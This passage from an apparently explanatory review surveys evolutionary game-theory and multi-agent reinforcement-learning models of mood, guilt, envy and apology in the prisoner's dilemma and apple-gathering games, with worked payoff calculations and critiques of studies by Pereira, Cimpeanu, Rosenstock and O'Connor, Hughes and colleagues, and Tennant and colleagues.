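| Starting mood | Defectors' points per game | Moody robots' points per game | Moody robots that became defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
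| Low (30) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 10 |
| Medium (50) | 1.86 | 1.57 | 5 |
| High (70) | 2.22 | 1.64 | 7 |

Defectors earned more in every case. Where the robots started in a high mood, cooperation rose quickly and then collapsed. A robot whose mood has passed 90 no longer acts on its anger, and being exploited hardly lowers its mood. At a mood of 95, with a partner whose average is 0.6 points higher than its own, an exploited robot loses 0.03 points of mood. Robots with lower moods still acted on their anger and stopped cooperating with the individuals that had cheated them. The largest loss was ten robots, from a low start, with a standard deviation of about ten across runs.

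Robots whose mood started high scored more than those whose mood started low. But each robot decided whom to copy by comparing scores, so its choice depended on how far ahead the defectors were.

### Can another strategy invade?

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread once nearly everyone uses it. Game theorists showed in the 1980s and 1990s that no strategy in the tit-for-tat family meets this standard in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Stability of Cooperation in Societies of Emotional and Moody Agents*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues argue that emotional agents do meet it if they start by cooperating and have time to learn about each partner before anyone reproduces.

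The test introduces an invader called the Oracle, which knows its partner's move in advance, cooperates with other Oracles and defects on everyone else. Emotional agents earn 3 points a round from one another. They soon become angry with any Oracle they know, which then gets 1 point a round from them, while newly arrived Oracles still get 5. If newcomers make up a share ε of the population, Oracles average 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. The invasion fails if ε is below one half, because this average is then less than 3. Moody agents fail the same test. Their mood drifts above 90, so they cooperate with everyone, and the Oracle gets 5 points from them every round.

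Collenette and colleagues chose the Oracle because no other strategy leaves an emotional agent with fewer points. They infer that agents that survive it can survive any invader. But an invader spreads by earning a lot itself, and the strategy that leaves its partner with the fewest points does not always earn the most. Against a Trustful agent, an invader can defect three times for 5 points each, then cooperate once for 0 points to win back the agent's gratitude. It averages 3.75 points a round, while Trustful agents earn 3 from one another. In the 2012 scores, Tester had already earned 668 points over 200 rounds with a Trustful partner, and a player choosing at random had earned 630, while two Trustful agents get 600 each.

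Responsive agents are harder to exploit, but they play tit-for-tat, so the older results on that strategy apply to them. An agent that always cooperates earns exactly as much among them as they do, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. Once there are enough of them, a defector can exploit them, as it does agents in a very high mood.

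## Evolutionary models: when guilt survives selection

Neither the 1997 simulation nor Staller and Petta's could show whether a sentiment would last among agents that give up whatever isn't working. Evolutionary game theory addresses this question with models in which agents play a game, compare scores and tend to copy those who earned more. A sentiment that loses points for its bearer dies out unless the bearer regains them some other way.

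### Selection and stability

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces evolutionary game theory to a 1973 mathematical study of contests between animals by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Points in these games stand for offspring in biology, and usually for success that others imitate in models of people or programs. A strategy's points depend on how common the other strategies are, so it may spread while rare and fail once common.

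Write π(A, B) for the points that strategy A earns against strategy B. A is evolutionarily stable if one of these holds for every alternative B:

- π(A, A) > π(B, A), or
- π(A, A) = π(B, A) and π(A, B) > π(B, B).

When nearly everyone plays A, both A players and a newcomer playing B mostly meet A players, so their success depends mainly on how well they do against A. The second line applies only if they do equally well against A. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is stable and cooperation is not, because defection earns more whatever the other player does.

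This test suits very large populations, where luck averages out. In a small one, a strategy can spread by chance. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, use a population of 100. In this kind of model, an agent with score f looks at another with score f′ and copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f′ − f)))

β is the strength of selection. If β is 0, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of copying another agent, whatever their scores. If β is 1, as in this study, it copies an agent one point ahead 73 per cent of the time and an agent one point behind 27 per cent of the time. If β is very large, it almost always copies a better performer and almost never a worse one.

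Now and then an agent also switches to a strategy at random. If this happens rarely, one strategy usually takes over the whole population before the next newcomer appears, and the researchers can calculate how much of the time each strategy spends in charge. There is a shortcut for comparing two strategies. In a large population, A is more likely to take over from B than B from A if

π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B)

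A strategy that meets this condition is called risk-dominant. It does better on average than its rival against a partner who is equally likely to play either one.

### A counter, a threshold and a price

Pereira and colleagues represent guilt in four steps:

1. Every agent has a guilt level, g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong. Here that means defecting.
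2. Every agent also has a threshold, G. Once g reaches G, an agent prone to guilt has to relieve it.
3. Relieving guilt lowers g by 1 and costs the agent γ points. The cost stands for a sincere apology or, if the agent can't apologise, for punishing itself. The partner receives nothing.
4. The agent may then switch from defecting to cooperating, depending on its strategy.

An agent's guilt lowers the score that other agents compare. This is a harder test for guilt than the theoretical models above, where guilt changed what an agent valued but not its material payoff.

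The main analysis covers only the two extremes, agents that feel guilty at once (G = 0) and agents that never do (G is infinite). Pereira and colleagues say that the results also hold for thresholds in between. There are five strategies:

| Code in the paper | First move | Prone to guilt | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | cooperates | no | cooperates |
| D | defects | no | defects |
| CGC | cooperates | yes | cooperates |
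| DGD | defects | yes | keeps defecting |
| DGC | defects | yes | switches to cooperation |

CGC never does anything to feel guilty about, so it behaves exactly like C. For short, call DGC a penitent and DGD a backslider.

The paper compares two versions of this society. With non-social guilt, an agent feels guilty whenever it defects, whatever its partner did. With social guilt, a defecting agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt.

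### Ten rounds between a penitent and a defector

One of the games in the paper lasts ten rounds and pays 2 points for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Suppose that guilt costs 2 points. These are the totals:

| | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Penitent, against a defector | −11 | 0 |
| Defector, against a penitent | 18 | 0 |
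| Each of two penitents | 7 | 7 |
| Each of two defectors | 0 | 0 |

When a penitent with non-social guilt meets a defector, both defect in the first round and score nothing. The penitent then loses 2 points to guilt and cooperates for the other nine rounds, losing 1 point in each, so it ends with −11. The defector gains 2 points in each of those nine rounds and ends with 18, whereas a penitent that meets another penitent ends with only 7. Defectors therefore do better against either type, and the penitents' share of the population falls however common they are.

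Social guilt removes the loss, because the penitent feels no guilt when it sees that the defector feels none, and so it keeps defecting. It scores as well against defectors as they do against each other, and it gains 7 points whenever it meets another penitent. Under the second condition of the stability test, defectors can therefore no longer keep penitents out.

The simulations agree with this arithmetic. Defectors dominated the society with non-social guilt at every guilt cost that Pereira and colleagues tried, while penitents were the most common type in the society with social guilt as long as guilt cost neither too little nor too much. For a penitent to have the upper hand over both kinds of defector, the cost must satisfy

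(T + P − R − S)/2 < γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P)

where T, R, P and S are the payoffs for exploiting, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited, and Ω is the number of rounds. In the example, γ must lie between 1 and 9.

The backslider sets the lower limit on guilt because it loses points after every defection. If guilt subtracts only half a point each time, a backslider among penitents earns 18 − 5 = 13 points, while the penitents earn 8.5 from one another. If guilt subtracts 2 points, the backslider ends up with −2. The first round sets the upper limit because two penitents both defect and both lose points to guilt. If they lose more than 9 points each, nine rounds of cooperation can't make up for it, and they would have scored higher without guilt.

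Pereira and colleagues describe the society with social guilt as reaching an evolutionarily stable state, but their payoff table does not quite support this. When guilt deducts 2 points, an unconditional cooperator among penitents loses 1 point in the first round and then gains 9, for a total of 8, while penitents earn 7 from one another because they feel guilt over their opening defection. Cooperators can therefore spread among penitents, and defectors can then spread among cooperators. When guilt deducts less than 1 point, backsliders invade instead. High cooperation here means that penitents dominate the population much of the time, but the population can still leave that state.

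The result also depends on guilt being visible and honest. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* explains that an apology in this model need not benefit the partner and counts as an honest expression of guilt. If an agent could instead display guilt without losing points and keep defecting, every penitent would believe it and cooperate from the second round, so the faker would earn 18 points from each of them. It would eliminate social guilt as thoroughly as an ordinary defector eliminates the non-social kind. The model leaves out this kind of mimic, which was a problem for Frank's theory.

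### When reading a partner costs something

Even when no agent fakes guilt, finding out what a partner feels takes effort, which the 2017 model left out. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) accounts for this effort by deducting an extra γs from the payoffs of social agents. It also puts social and non-social guilt in the same population. The model drops the redundant CGC strategy and splits penitents and backsliders into social and non-social types, which makes six strategies with C and D.

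They describe the game by what cooperation costs the player, c, and what it brings the partner, b. With c = 1 and b = 2, the payoffs are the same as in the example above. A social penitent then has the upper hand over a defector if

γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

Over ten rounds, this becomes γ + 11γs < 9, so one point of social cost has the same effect as 11 points of guilt. This is because, in the payoff table of *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), an earlier version of the study, a social penitent incurs the social cost once when it meets another penitent but in all ten rounds when it meets a defector. If guilt takes away 2 points, the social cost must stay below about 0.64. Raising b to 4 lifts that limit to about 2.3.

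The extra cost also gives an advantage to non-social penitents, which don't watch for guilt in others. Among penitents, everyone reforms anyway, so an agent that doesn't watch scores slightly better. But once most agents have stopped watching, defectors can exploit them. When both costs are low enough, the advantage cycles from social guilt to non-social guilt to defection and back to social guilt.

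Cimpeanu and colleagues find that when all 100 agents can meet one another, non-social guilt never becomes established. Social guilt does if being social reduces an agent's payoff only slightly, and cooperation peaks when guilt reduces payoff by about as much as cooperating does. When guilt reduces payoff by more than this, unconditional cooperators displace the guilt-prone agents and defectors displace the cooperators, which is consistent with the payoff table.

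### Agents that meet only their neighbours

Because people and programs usually deal with a limited set of partners, Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried two kinds of network in which agents play with and copy only their neighbours. One was a square grid of 30 by 30 agents, with opposite edges joined so that every agent has four neighbours. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, built by adding agents one at a time and linking each new agent preferentially to those that already have many links. Agents in this network also have four neighbours on average, but most have fewer and a few hubs have very many.

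All six strategies were equally common at the start. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over the last 100,000. They repeated each setting 30 times on the grid and 20 times on each of ten scale-free networks. They set b at 2 or 4 and tried a range of guilt costs and several social costs, including 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

On the grid with b = 2, social penitents dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8 if the social cost was at most 0.1. With b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated across much of the range, and social penitents dominated only at high guilt costs. Some non-social penitents also survived at intermediate guilt costs when the social cost was above zero. On the scale-free networks with b = 4, non-social penitents were common across the whole range of costs, and cooperation was higher than on the grid.

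On the grid, neighbours can protect penitents. Suppose that b is 4, guilt costs 2 points, and a straight border separates a block of non-social penitents from a block of defectors. An agent's score is the sum of its average points per round with each of its four neighbours. Two penitents average 2.5 points each. When a penitent meets a defector, the penitent averages −1.1 and the defector 3.6.

A penitent on the border has three penitents and one defector as neighbours, so it scores 7.5 − 1.1 = 6.4. The defector facing it has one penitent and three defectors as neighbours and scores 3.6. With β at 1, a defector comparing itself with that penitent copies it 94 per cent of the time, so penitents spread. With b = 2, the penitent scores 1.0 and the defector 1.8, so defectors spread instead.

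A defector that appears inside the block does well at first, earning 14.4 points from four penitents, but then its neighbours copy it and it has no one left to exploit. Hubs make this effect stronger. A penitent hub with 40 penitent neighbours scores 100. A defecting hub in the same place would score 144, then nothing once all its neighbours had copied it. The penitent hub's lasting advantage depends on adding up points over all its partners. If agents compared their average score per partner, having more partners would not by itself make an agent more likely to be copied.

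Networks also protect cooperators who feel no guilt, as the results on the grid with b = 4 show, so not all of the cooperation in these simulations comes from guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues rightly plot the cooperation due to the network alone beside some of the scale-free results. Their model leaves out mistakes, so an agent defects only when its strategy prescribes defection.

### Apologies worth believing

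*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) focuses on both mistakes and fakers. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. After each round, another follows with probability n, so a game lasts 1/(1 − n) rounds on average, or 20 when n is 0.95. In each round, a player has a small chance, usually 1 per cent, of doing the opposite of what it intended.

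In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, an agent playing grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match. In a 20-round match between two such agents, the chance that at least one defects by accident is about a third, and after that they never cooperate again. A guilt-prone agent plays the same way except that it apologises after defecting by accident and forgives a partner that apologises. The other three types are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and fakers, which always defect and always apologise. The guilt-prone agents regret accidental defections, unlike the penitents of the 2017 model, which regret defections they intended.

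A guilt-prone agent loses c points by apologizing and a faker loses d points, and a faker's apology succeeds with probability p. Rosenstock and O'Connor allow for fakers to succeed because people can't detect guilt perfectly, as it has no standard facial expression or posture.

Suppose first that nobody can tell a fake apology from a sincere one, so p is 1. A faker then exploits its partner in every round and gets 3 − d each time, while two guilt-prone agents get about 2 each. Faking stops being worthwhile when d, the points lost by apologizing, is greater than 1. This loss hardly affects sincere agents, because they apologize about once in a hundred rounds, while the faker apologizes in every round. Rosenstock and O'Connor explain that an apology regains a long stretch of cooperation for the guilt-prone agent but gives the faker only one more chance to cheat.

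If some fakes fail, a lower cost is enough. A simplified version of the model makes the exchange between the two explicit. Leave out accidents, and assume that after one failed apology the faker's partner defects for good and the faker stops apologising. Faking then does worse than honest cooperation if

d > (1 − n(2 − p)) / (1 − n)

With 20 rounds on average, an apology that lowers the apologiser's payoff by just over 0.05 is enough to keep out a faker that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the faker succeeds less than about 94.7 per cent of the time, apologies don't need to lower the payoff at all. With five rounds on average, the faker has less to lose by being found out, so apologies that don't lower the payoff keep it out only if at least a quarter of the fakes fail.

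Rosenstock and O'Connor's full calculations follow the same pattern. Guilt is stable under a wider range of conditions when matches are long, apologies are hard to fake, or apologising lowers payoffs enough to deter fakers. Mistakes also help guilt in one respect, because they make it harder for unconditional cooperators to spread as they can among the penitents of the 2017 model. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a cooperator that defects by mistake does not apologise, so its guilt-prone partner stops trusting it.

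A stable strategy still has to become common. To estimate how likely this is, Rosenstock and O'Connor started 10,000 simulated populations from different mixtures of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers, with n at 0.95, and counted how many ended up entirely guilt-prone and how many entirely defecting. When fakers succeeded 95 per cent of the time, populations were most likely to become entirely guilt-prone if apologisers lost 0.4 points per apology. When fakers succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the best penalty was 0.2 points. When they succeeded less often than that, any penalty made this outcome less likely, because it hurt sincere apologisers and did little extra to stop fakers. Guilt-prone agents did best when fakers lost more points than sincere apologisers, which could happen if people demand more from someone whose remorse looks doubtful.

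Unconditional defection is always stable in this model. A lone guilt-prone agent among defectors has nobody to make up with, so the model explains how guilt can last better than how it began. Rosenstock and O'Connor also acknowledge that they do not explain how apologising and forgiving came together in one strategy. They model guilt purely as behaviour, arguing that people are known to have guilt, so it is enough to show when the behaviour it causes would be advantageous.

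### Guilt about unfairness

What triggers guilt can matter as much as its size. *Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) defines guilt as the gap, by the agent's own moral standard, between the actual outcome and the best one the agent could have reached given what its partner did. The paper tries two standards for rating an outcome, the players' total points (from the economist John Harsanyi) and the points of whoever has least (from the philosopher John Rawls).

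With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator lowers the two players' total payoff from 6 to 5, which gives a Harsanyi agent 1 point of guilt. Defecting on a defector lowers it from 5 to 2, which gives 3 points, so the agent feels worse about protecting itself than about cheating. If k is the weight it gives to guilt, it cooperates with defectors when k is above 1/3 and with everyone when k is above 2.

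Exploiting a cooperator lowers the worse-off player's score from 3 to 0, so a Rawls agent cooperates with a cooperator once k is above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector would lower the worse-off player's score from 1 to 0, so the agent would feel guilty about letting itself be exploited, and it never cooperates with a partner it expects to defect.

Gaudou and colleagues' agents learn by fictitious play rather than by copying one another. Each agent expects its partner to cooperate as often as it has so far and chooses the best reply. A Rawls agent with k = 1 cooperates as long as its partner has done so in more than two thirds of their past rounds. The results above suggest that selection would favour Rawls agents over Harsanyi agents with strong guilt, which behave like unconditional cooperators and are just as easy to exploit. A Rawls agent stops cooperating once it has learned that its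 partner often defects. Emiliano Lorini and Roland Mühlenbernd later studied guilt about breaking Rawls's norm under both evolution and learning.

### Copying feelings instead of moves

In most spatial models, agents copy a neighbour's complete strategy, but in *Evolution of Emotions on Networks Leads to the Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2013), Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and colleagues had them copy an emotional disposition. Each player has one probability of cooperating with partners who earn less than it does, called sympathy, and another for partners who earn more, called envy. Players copy these two numbers from more successful neighbours. Cooperation was more common than when players copied moves, and a single emotional profile, which depended on whether the network had hubs, eventually took over.

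*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) criticises the classical models for reducing agents to fixed strategies and the world to a payoff table. It instead uses a language model to simulate agents of different moral types. Selfish agents did badly in every setting. Agents that helped everyone did well, partly because nobody could misread their behaviour, so they avoided the disadvantages that moral judgement created for others. This is nearly the reverse of the guilt models, where unconditional cooperators allow defectors to spread. But the researchers still chose which moral types to include, and a language model has tendencies of its own from training.

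### The missing competitor

Selection can only choose among the strategies that a modeller supplies, and the guilt models leave out an obvious one. None of the strategies in the two studies by Pereira and his colleagues is tit-for-tat. It is easy to add to the ten-round game with a guilt cost of 2, assuming that a social penitent keeps cooperating once it has reformed:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a social penitent | Against a defector |
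|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| **Social penitent** | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In this game, tit-for-tat players earn more than penitents, who defect first and feel guilty afterwards, whether the rest of the population is made up of penitents or tit-for-tat players. This is true for any guilt cost above zero. Tit-for-tat also has an advantage over defectors, and because it responds to what a partner did, it requires no information about what the partner feels.

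The comparison favors tit-for-tat because nobody in this game makes mistakes. Rosenstock and O'Connor include mistakes, but the only reciprocator they compare with guilt is grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. A more generous version of tit-for-tat would recover from many mistakes without an apology. Measuring how much guilt adds would require testing it against such a strategy in a population with both mistakes and fakers.

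## Learning agents whose rewards include a moral sentiment

In the evolutionary models, agents could only adopt strategies that a modeller had supplied. A learning agent starts without a strategy and develops one by trial and error, so it may learn behaviour that nobody specified. However, its designer still decides what it is rewarded for, and can make guilt or envy part of that reward.

### How selfish learners end up defecting

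In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward it will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

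R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random in case another action works better.

Suppose two such agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each receives its own points as its reward. At first both move at random. With the standard payoffs, cooperating with a random partner earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so both agents begin to defect more. Once the partner mostly defects, cooperating earns close to 0 and defecting close to 1, so both keep defecting. Two tit-for-tat players would do much better, but an agent gains from cooperating only if its partner has already learned to reciprocate,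 and this partner is learning to defect.

A designer can change this by adding an intrinsic reward, meaning one that does not come from the game, such as a penalty for exploiting a cooperative partner. The agent learns from the sum of this and the game's reward, which corresponds to subjective utility in the theoretical models. Unlike the agents in those models, a learning agent has to discover by experience which behaviour yields a high total.

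In an early example, *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas* (Yu, Zhang and Ren, 2013), agents appraise their situation by their own wellbeing and by social fairness, and the resulting emotion serves as an intrinsic reward. The agents' behaviour depended on how the researchers combined the two appraisals, and only some combinations led to cooperation. Yu, Zhang, Ren and a fourth colleague later applied the approach to spatial dilemmas in *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas* (2015).

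### Guilt and envy in two apple-gathering games

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) moved the idea from payoff tables to an environment closer to a video game, and most of the later work described here builds on it. Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only a small area around itself, and get 1 point for every apple they eat. They can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

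In the game Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. Waste keeps collecting in the river, and the game starts with too much for any apples to grow. An agent that leaves the field to clean the river gets no reward for cleaning, while the agents that stay eat the apples that grow as a result.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. The chance that an apple reappears at a given spot is 5 per cent per step with three or more apples close by, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. An agent that eats an apple gets a point immediately, but regrowth then slows for all five agents over the following tens or hundreds of steps. Selfish learners did badly in both games, partly because it is hard to learn from experience that a shortage now resulted from something eaten long before.

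Hughes and colleagues started from the Fehr-Schmidt formula. They call its dislike of having less than others a simplified model of envy, and its dislike of having more a simplified model of guilt. In a game with many steps, agents rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would mean little. Each agent instead has a running score, which its latest reward r raises or lowers while older rewards fade:

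e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t)

If γλ were 0.9, for example, an apple would count for 1 when the agent eats it and for about 0.35 ten steps later. All agents can see one another's running scores. In a group of N, agent i learns from this subjective reward, with the sums taken over every other agent j:

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The number α measures envy and β measures guilt. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running score of 10 and the other four have 0. At every step, the leading agent loses 0.5 points if it is prone to guilt, and an envious agent among the other four loses 12.5.

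Such an agent has an immediate reason to use the beam. Firing loses it 1 point and puts it slightly behind the other three, which adds 3.75 points of envy, but removes the 12.5-point loss it had before. A selfish agent would lose 1 point and gain nothing straight away.

### Why each feeling worked in only one game

Guilt greatly improved cooperation in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement when all five agents had it, but a single envious agent could make the whole group's harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much.

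According to Hughes and colleagues, a guilty agent in Cleanup quickly learns that the fastest way to reduce its guilt is to clean, because cleaning grows apples for others to eat. In Harvest, guilt depends on the exact, constantly changing arrangement of apples, so agents learn restraint poorly from it. A fine, by contrast, penalizes an agent when and where it overeats. Fines can discourage agents from staying in the apple field in Cleanup, but they do not make cleaning more attractive.

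They tested this explanation by delaying the intrinsic reward, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the feelings helped by warning agents early of harm that would otherwise have shown up much later. The selfish agents used the same learning method in the same games, so the experiment is also good evidence that the added reward caused the cooperation. The designers chose the reward and searched for weights that worked, but they did not tell the agents to clean, or that two cleaners would be enough, so the agents had more to discover than in the 1997 simulation.

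Guilt worked only when most of the group had it. A simplified calculation by Hughes and colleagues shows why. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c, a defector earns the larger amount d, and a share s of a large group cooperates. The average member then earns (d − c)s less than a defector. If guilt costs the defector a times this gap, defecting is worth

d − a(d − c)s

which is less than c only when a · s is above 1. With a at 2, for instance, more than half the group must already be cooperating. This happens early in Cleanup, where the first things agents learn produce several cooperators, but not in Harvest, where they first learn to grab apples. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

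Envy worked when only a few agents had it, but the group lost much of the benefit to fines. In a simple two-player test, an envious agent that began with half as many apples as its neighbour pressed a button that destroyed the neighbour's remaining apples, although it gained nothing by doing so. In a different test, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples.

### Judging another agent's situation by one's own experience

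In these games, agents can see each other's rewards. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but a self-driving car cannot see the reward that a rival manufacturer's car is learning from.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction to what another agent sees and does. An agent that has learned that eating an apple brings 1 point will predict that another agent also gets 1 point for eating one. The method resembles sympathy as Adam Smith described it. Its estimates are accurate only to the extent that the other agent values the same things.

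One test was a game called Escape Room. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever in the same step, losing 1 point each, before those waiting at the door can leave and get 10 points each. The best possible total is 17 points, with two agents at the door gaining 20 and three at the lever losing 3. Selfish learners never learned to pull the lever and scored 0. The best versions of the self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

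In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. Mohamed and colleagues think the true running scores misled them, because an agent that has just eaten appears to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. The most successful self-referenced agents avoided this mistake by also estimating what the other agent was likely to earn next.

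The study also shows that a group can have a high total while dividing rewards and work very unequally. The most productive Cleanup group consisted of benevolent agents, which gain when others do, and these agents could see the true rewards. They collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. A group of self-referenced, inequity-averse agents collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

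The results in Harvest were less encouraging, both for estimated rewards and for the original method. Agents that could see the true rewards collected more than self-referenced ones, with one exception. When Mohamed and colleagues rebuilt the inequity-averse agent of 2018, seven of them averaged a combined −1,935 points per episode, because they either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Each hit takes a total of 51 points from the two agents involved, so the combined score equals about 38 hits with no apples collected. The new experiment used a different learning algorithm, a different map and more agents, so the earlier success of envy in Harvest may depend on details of the set-up.

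Estimating others' rewards had other limits. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimate of future earnings misled them and cooperation between inequity-averse agents collapsed, although benevolent agents still did well with a different version of the method. During training, agents also need to know what the others see and do. Two car makers, for example, could keep their cars' goals private but would have to share their cars' observations and actions.

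### Moral types in three games

Guilt and envy are only two of the feelings or principles that a reward could represent. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi compared several in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They paired six types of Q-learner in every combination for 10,000 rounds, repeated each pairing 100 times, and let each agent see both players' moves in the previous round. They used three games with these payoffs for the player:

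| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (Chicken) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The selfish type learns from these points. For the moral types, a moral reward replaces the points. In the prisoner's dilemma the six rewards work out as follows:

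| Type | Reward | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own points | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | both players' points added together | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round | 0 | 0 | 0 or −5 | 0 or −5 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference in points divided by their sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
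| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | equal parts equality and kindness | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with one another in every run of every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner exploited all four in every run. The rewards in the table explain most of this. Whatever its partner does, a utilitarian gets 1 more for cooperating than for defecting, and a kind agent gets 5 more. The mixed agent is also rewarded for equality, but when it meets a defector, its reward for kindness outweighs this by 0.7 to 0.5. These agents' rewards do not count their own points separately, so being exploited does not discourage them. The kind agent's cooperation is also unsurprising because its designers rewarded it for cooperating.

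The deontological agent's result is more surprising, because its norm does not require it to cooperate with defectors. After its partner defects, its reward is 0 whichever move it makes. Its estimates all start at 0, so by the published learning rule the two moves stay tied. The program apparently broke the tie in favour of cooperation. An agent that broke the tie the other way would have followed the norm equally well without being open to exploitation.

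The equality agent did protect itself from a selfish partner. It always ended up defecting, because equal low scores earn it the same reward as equal high ones. For the same reason, two equality agents defected on each other in half of the runs. They also exploited the more cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, though this slowly disappeared with longer training. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, two equality agents still defected on each other 40 per cent of the time. Overall, agents rewarded for equality produced less equality than the four cooperative types did.

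Selfish agents were less exploitative in the other two games, cooperating with the four cooperative types in more than 40 per cent of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and more than 55 per cent in the stag hunt. This may be partly because partners move almost at random in the early rounds. At that stage, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma brings 3 points on average and cooperating brings 2, but in the other two games both moves bring an average of 3. Even so, selfish agents did not always learn the best move for themselves. In the stag hunt, they still exploited cooperative partners in up to 43 per cent of runs, although cooperating would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 4.

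### When agents choose their partners

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, a 2024 study by the same three researchers, simulates populations of 16 agents. The nine types of agent are the selfish agent, four moral types (all except the mixed one), and their four opposites, such as an agent rewarded for defecting. Each population contains eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent sees what all the others did last, picks a partner, and plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

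Partner choice should favour cooperators, and it led to cooperation in an earlier experiment with only selfish learners. In mixed populations, the effect depended on what each type of agent looked for in a partner. When utilitarian or kind agents were in the majority, about 70 per cent of moves were cooperative by the end. With a deontological majority, the figure was about 60 per cent, although the deontological agents almost always cooperated.

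The difference arose because deontological agents preferred to play with the most aggressive partners, who then exploited them. Their penalty applied only when they defected against a partner whose last move was cooperative, so they could never break their norm with a known defector. Agents moved at random 5 per cent of the time, so an agent that meant to cooperate still defected about once in 40 games. With a penalty of 5, playing a cooperator reduced its moral reward by about 0.125 per game. Losing game points to a defector did not affect its reward, so even this small reduction was enough to make it prefer defectors. Deontological agents earned the fewest game points of any type while collecting high moral rewards.

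A person who is afraid of letting friends down could avoid guilt in the same way, by having no friends, but other wants presumably make this unattractive. The evolutionary models included a competing incentive because they subtracted guilt from material points. An agent that learns from its moral reward alone has no such incentive.

Selfish agents cooperated most when equality agents were in the majority, doing so about 40 per cent of the time. In most other populations, they cooperated little more often than their random moves alone would produce. Tennant and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. Another reason may be that an equality agent does best by matching its partner's move, as tit-for-tat does, which makes cooperating with it more worthwhile. However, the population with an equality majority cooperated less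 overall than those with other moral majorities.

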